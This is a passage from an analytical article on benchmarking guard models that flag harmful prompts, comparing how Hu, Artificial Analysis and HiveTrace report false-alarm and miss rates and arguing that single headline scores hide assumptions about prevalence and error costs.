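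Because Hu reports both rates, readers can apply them to other shares of harmful content. Hu does this for six open-weight general-purpose models, using a formula that adds up false alarms and misses, with each miss counted as one, five or ten false alarms. When 1% of content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error of the six at all three weights. But the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. At a weight of ten, flagging nothing has a weighted error of 0.10 per item, compared with 0.15 for OLMo-2-7B, and the gap is wider at the other two weights. With 1% harmful content, none of the six would be worth using unless it raised fewer false alarms on ordinary content than on these test items. By the same formula, gpt-4.1-mini, which Hu tested only for reference, beats flagging nothing at a weight of ten, with a weighted error of 0.08, but does not beat it at the two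 lower weights.

### Artificial Analysis's comparison

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The test used 7,232 prompts from three datasets: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use words often found in unsafe requests.

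The headline figure is the average F1 over the three datasets, weighted equally so that ToxicChat does not dominate. Equal weighting does not correct for F1's dependence on the share of harmful cases in each dataset. A guard model with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on every dataset would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest but only about 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic.

Artificial Analysis then charts recall against specificity, with a view for each dataset, because F1 does not distinguish false negatives from false positives. It suggests favouring specificity in a consumer chat service and recall in a clinical tool. A reader can approximately reconstruct each confusion matrix from these two rates and the public label counts. The rates are based on the yes/no verdict each model gave under one prompt. Artificial Analysis wrote the policy for models that need a written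 one, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Leaderboards that plot both error rates

HiveTrace's leaderboard plots each guard model's FPR on the horizontal axis and its miss rate on the vertical axis. A perfect model would be in the bottom left corner. For a collapsed classifier, the two rates add up to 100%, so it lies on the diagonal from "always safe" at the top left to "always unsafe" at the bottom right. A model's vertical distance below this line is its TPR − FPR.

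Each point is an average over several datasets. If every dataset contains both labels, averaging cannot make a collapsed classifier look good. For example, a model that flags everything in half the datasets and nothing in the other half has an average FPR of 50% and an average miss rate of 50%, which puts it on the diagonal.

Datasets with only one label remove this protection, because a harmful-only dataset counts towards the miss rate alone and a harmless-only dataset towards the FPR alone. Here is a made-up example:

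| Dataset | FPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 50% | 50% |
| Only harmful, easy | none | 0% |
| Only harmless, easy | 0% | none |
| Average on the plot | 25% | 25% |

The model appears to catch 75% of harmful cases and flag 25% of harmless ones, but it does no better than chance on the only dataset that tests whether it can tell them apart. HiveTrace partly avoids this problem by combining the harmful and harmless halves of some datasets, which works if the two halves cover similar topics.

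Plain averages across datasets also ignore the size of each dataset. A model that flags none of 5,000 harmless prompts in one dataset and 20 of 50 in another has an average FPR of 20%, although it flags only 0.4% of all prompts. HiveTrace warns that it publishes no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

HiveTrace also ranks models by a single score. It takes the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR for each dataset, then the harmonic mean over the datasets in a group, and finally the geometric mean over groups. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest value, so one failure has a large effect. Dataset scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. Like g-mean², the dataset score stays the same when the two rates are swapped. A coin flip scores 0.5. The formula for the final score covers only groups that score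 above zero, and HiveTrace does not explain how it treats a guard that always answers "unsafe" in one dataset, which gives that dataset and its group a score of zero. If the calculation left that group out, a total failure would lower the model's final score less than a near-total one.

### Is one headline number enough?

A single number lets readers rank models clearly. Someone choosing from 14 guard models may not want to study 14 pairs of rates, and the pairs don't produce a ranking when one model has fewer misses and another has fewer false alarms. If a benchmark fixes its headline measure in advance, developers also can't simply advertise whichever rate looks better.

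But a ranking of such models depends on how common harmful cases are and how serious each type of error is, and a single number builds in assumptions about both. Hu's results for four guard models on six of the seven datasets illustrate this. The last two columns give the net benefit per 10,000 messages, measured in catches, for an operator who accepts nine false alarms per catch. These figures assume that the measured rates carry over to the operator's messages.

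| Guard model | FPR | Miss rate | TPR − FPR | Net benefit, 10% harmful | Net benefit, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.76 | 760 | −55 |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 646 | −122 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.61 | 607 | 13 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.46 | 460 | 8 |

WildGuard ranks first by TPR − FPR and at a prevalence of 10%. At a prevalence of 1%, Llama Guard 3 ranks first, and WildGuard does worse than flagging nothing. Only WildGuard's lead over Aegis holds in every case, because WildGuard has both a lower false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Even that lead may not hold on new data, since both models were trained on data that overlaps with one of the test datasets.

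A benchmark can keep its headline number and also report the two rates and the label counts. This takes little space and lets readers who weigh the two kinds of error differently rank the classifiers themselves.

### What each publisher reports

| Source and subject | Rates given | Test cases | Threshold or setting | Can a reader rebuild the confusion matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Multi-policy accuracy, F1 | Internal set, OpenAI's 2022 set, ToxicChat | Reasoning effort not stated | No |
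| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Safe handling of harmful requests, helpfulness on legitimate ones | Deliberately difficult conversations | Model without system-level safeguards | Not for a classifier, because the rates describe the model's replies |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Harmless replies to harmful requests, refusals of benign ones | Separate harmful and benign sets | No numerical threshold, because the model itself refuses | Not for a classifier, for the same reason |
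| Interconnects, quoting Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 | Share of sessions without a fallback | Live sessions without true labels | Safeguards at launch | No |
| Harsh and colleagues, 14 models | Recall, precision, F1, accuracy, AUC, MCC | 43,393 unsafe and 35,938 safe items | Models' own verdicts, "controversial" counted as unsafe | Yes, from the tables; the printed matrices mostly disagree |
| Hu, general-purpose and guard models | FPR, miss rate, accuracy, F1 | About 1,400 items, half of them harmful | One fixed prompt for general-purpose models, native verdicts for guards | Yes, from the released verdicts |
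| Artificial Analysis, guard models | F1, recall, specificity | 7,232 prompts from three datasets | One prompt per model, yes/no verdicts | Approximately, with the public label counts |
| HiveTrace, guard models | Average FPR and miss rate, composite score | Several datasets, some with one label, sizes not published | Not given in the methodology | No |
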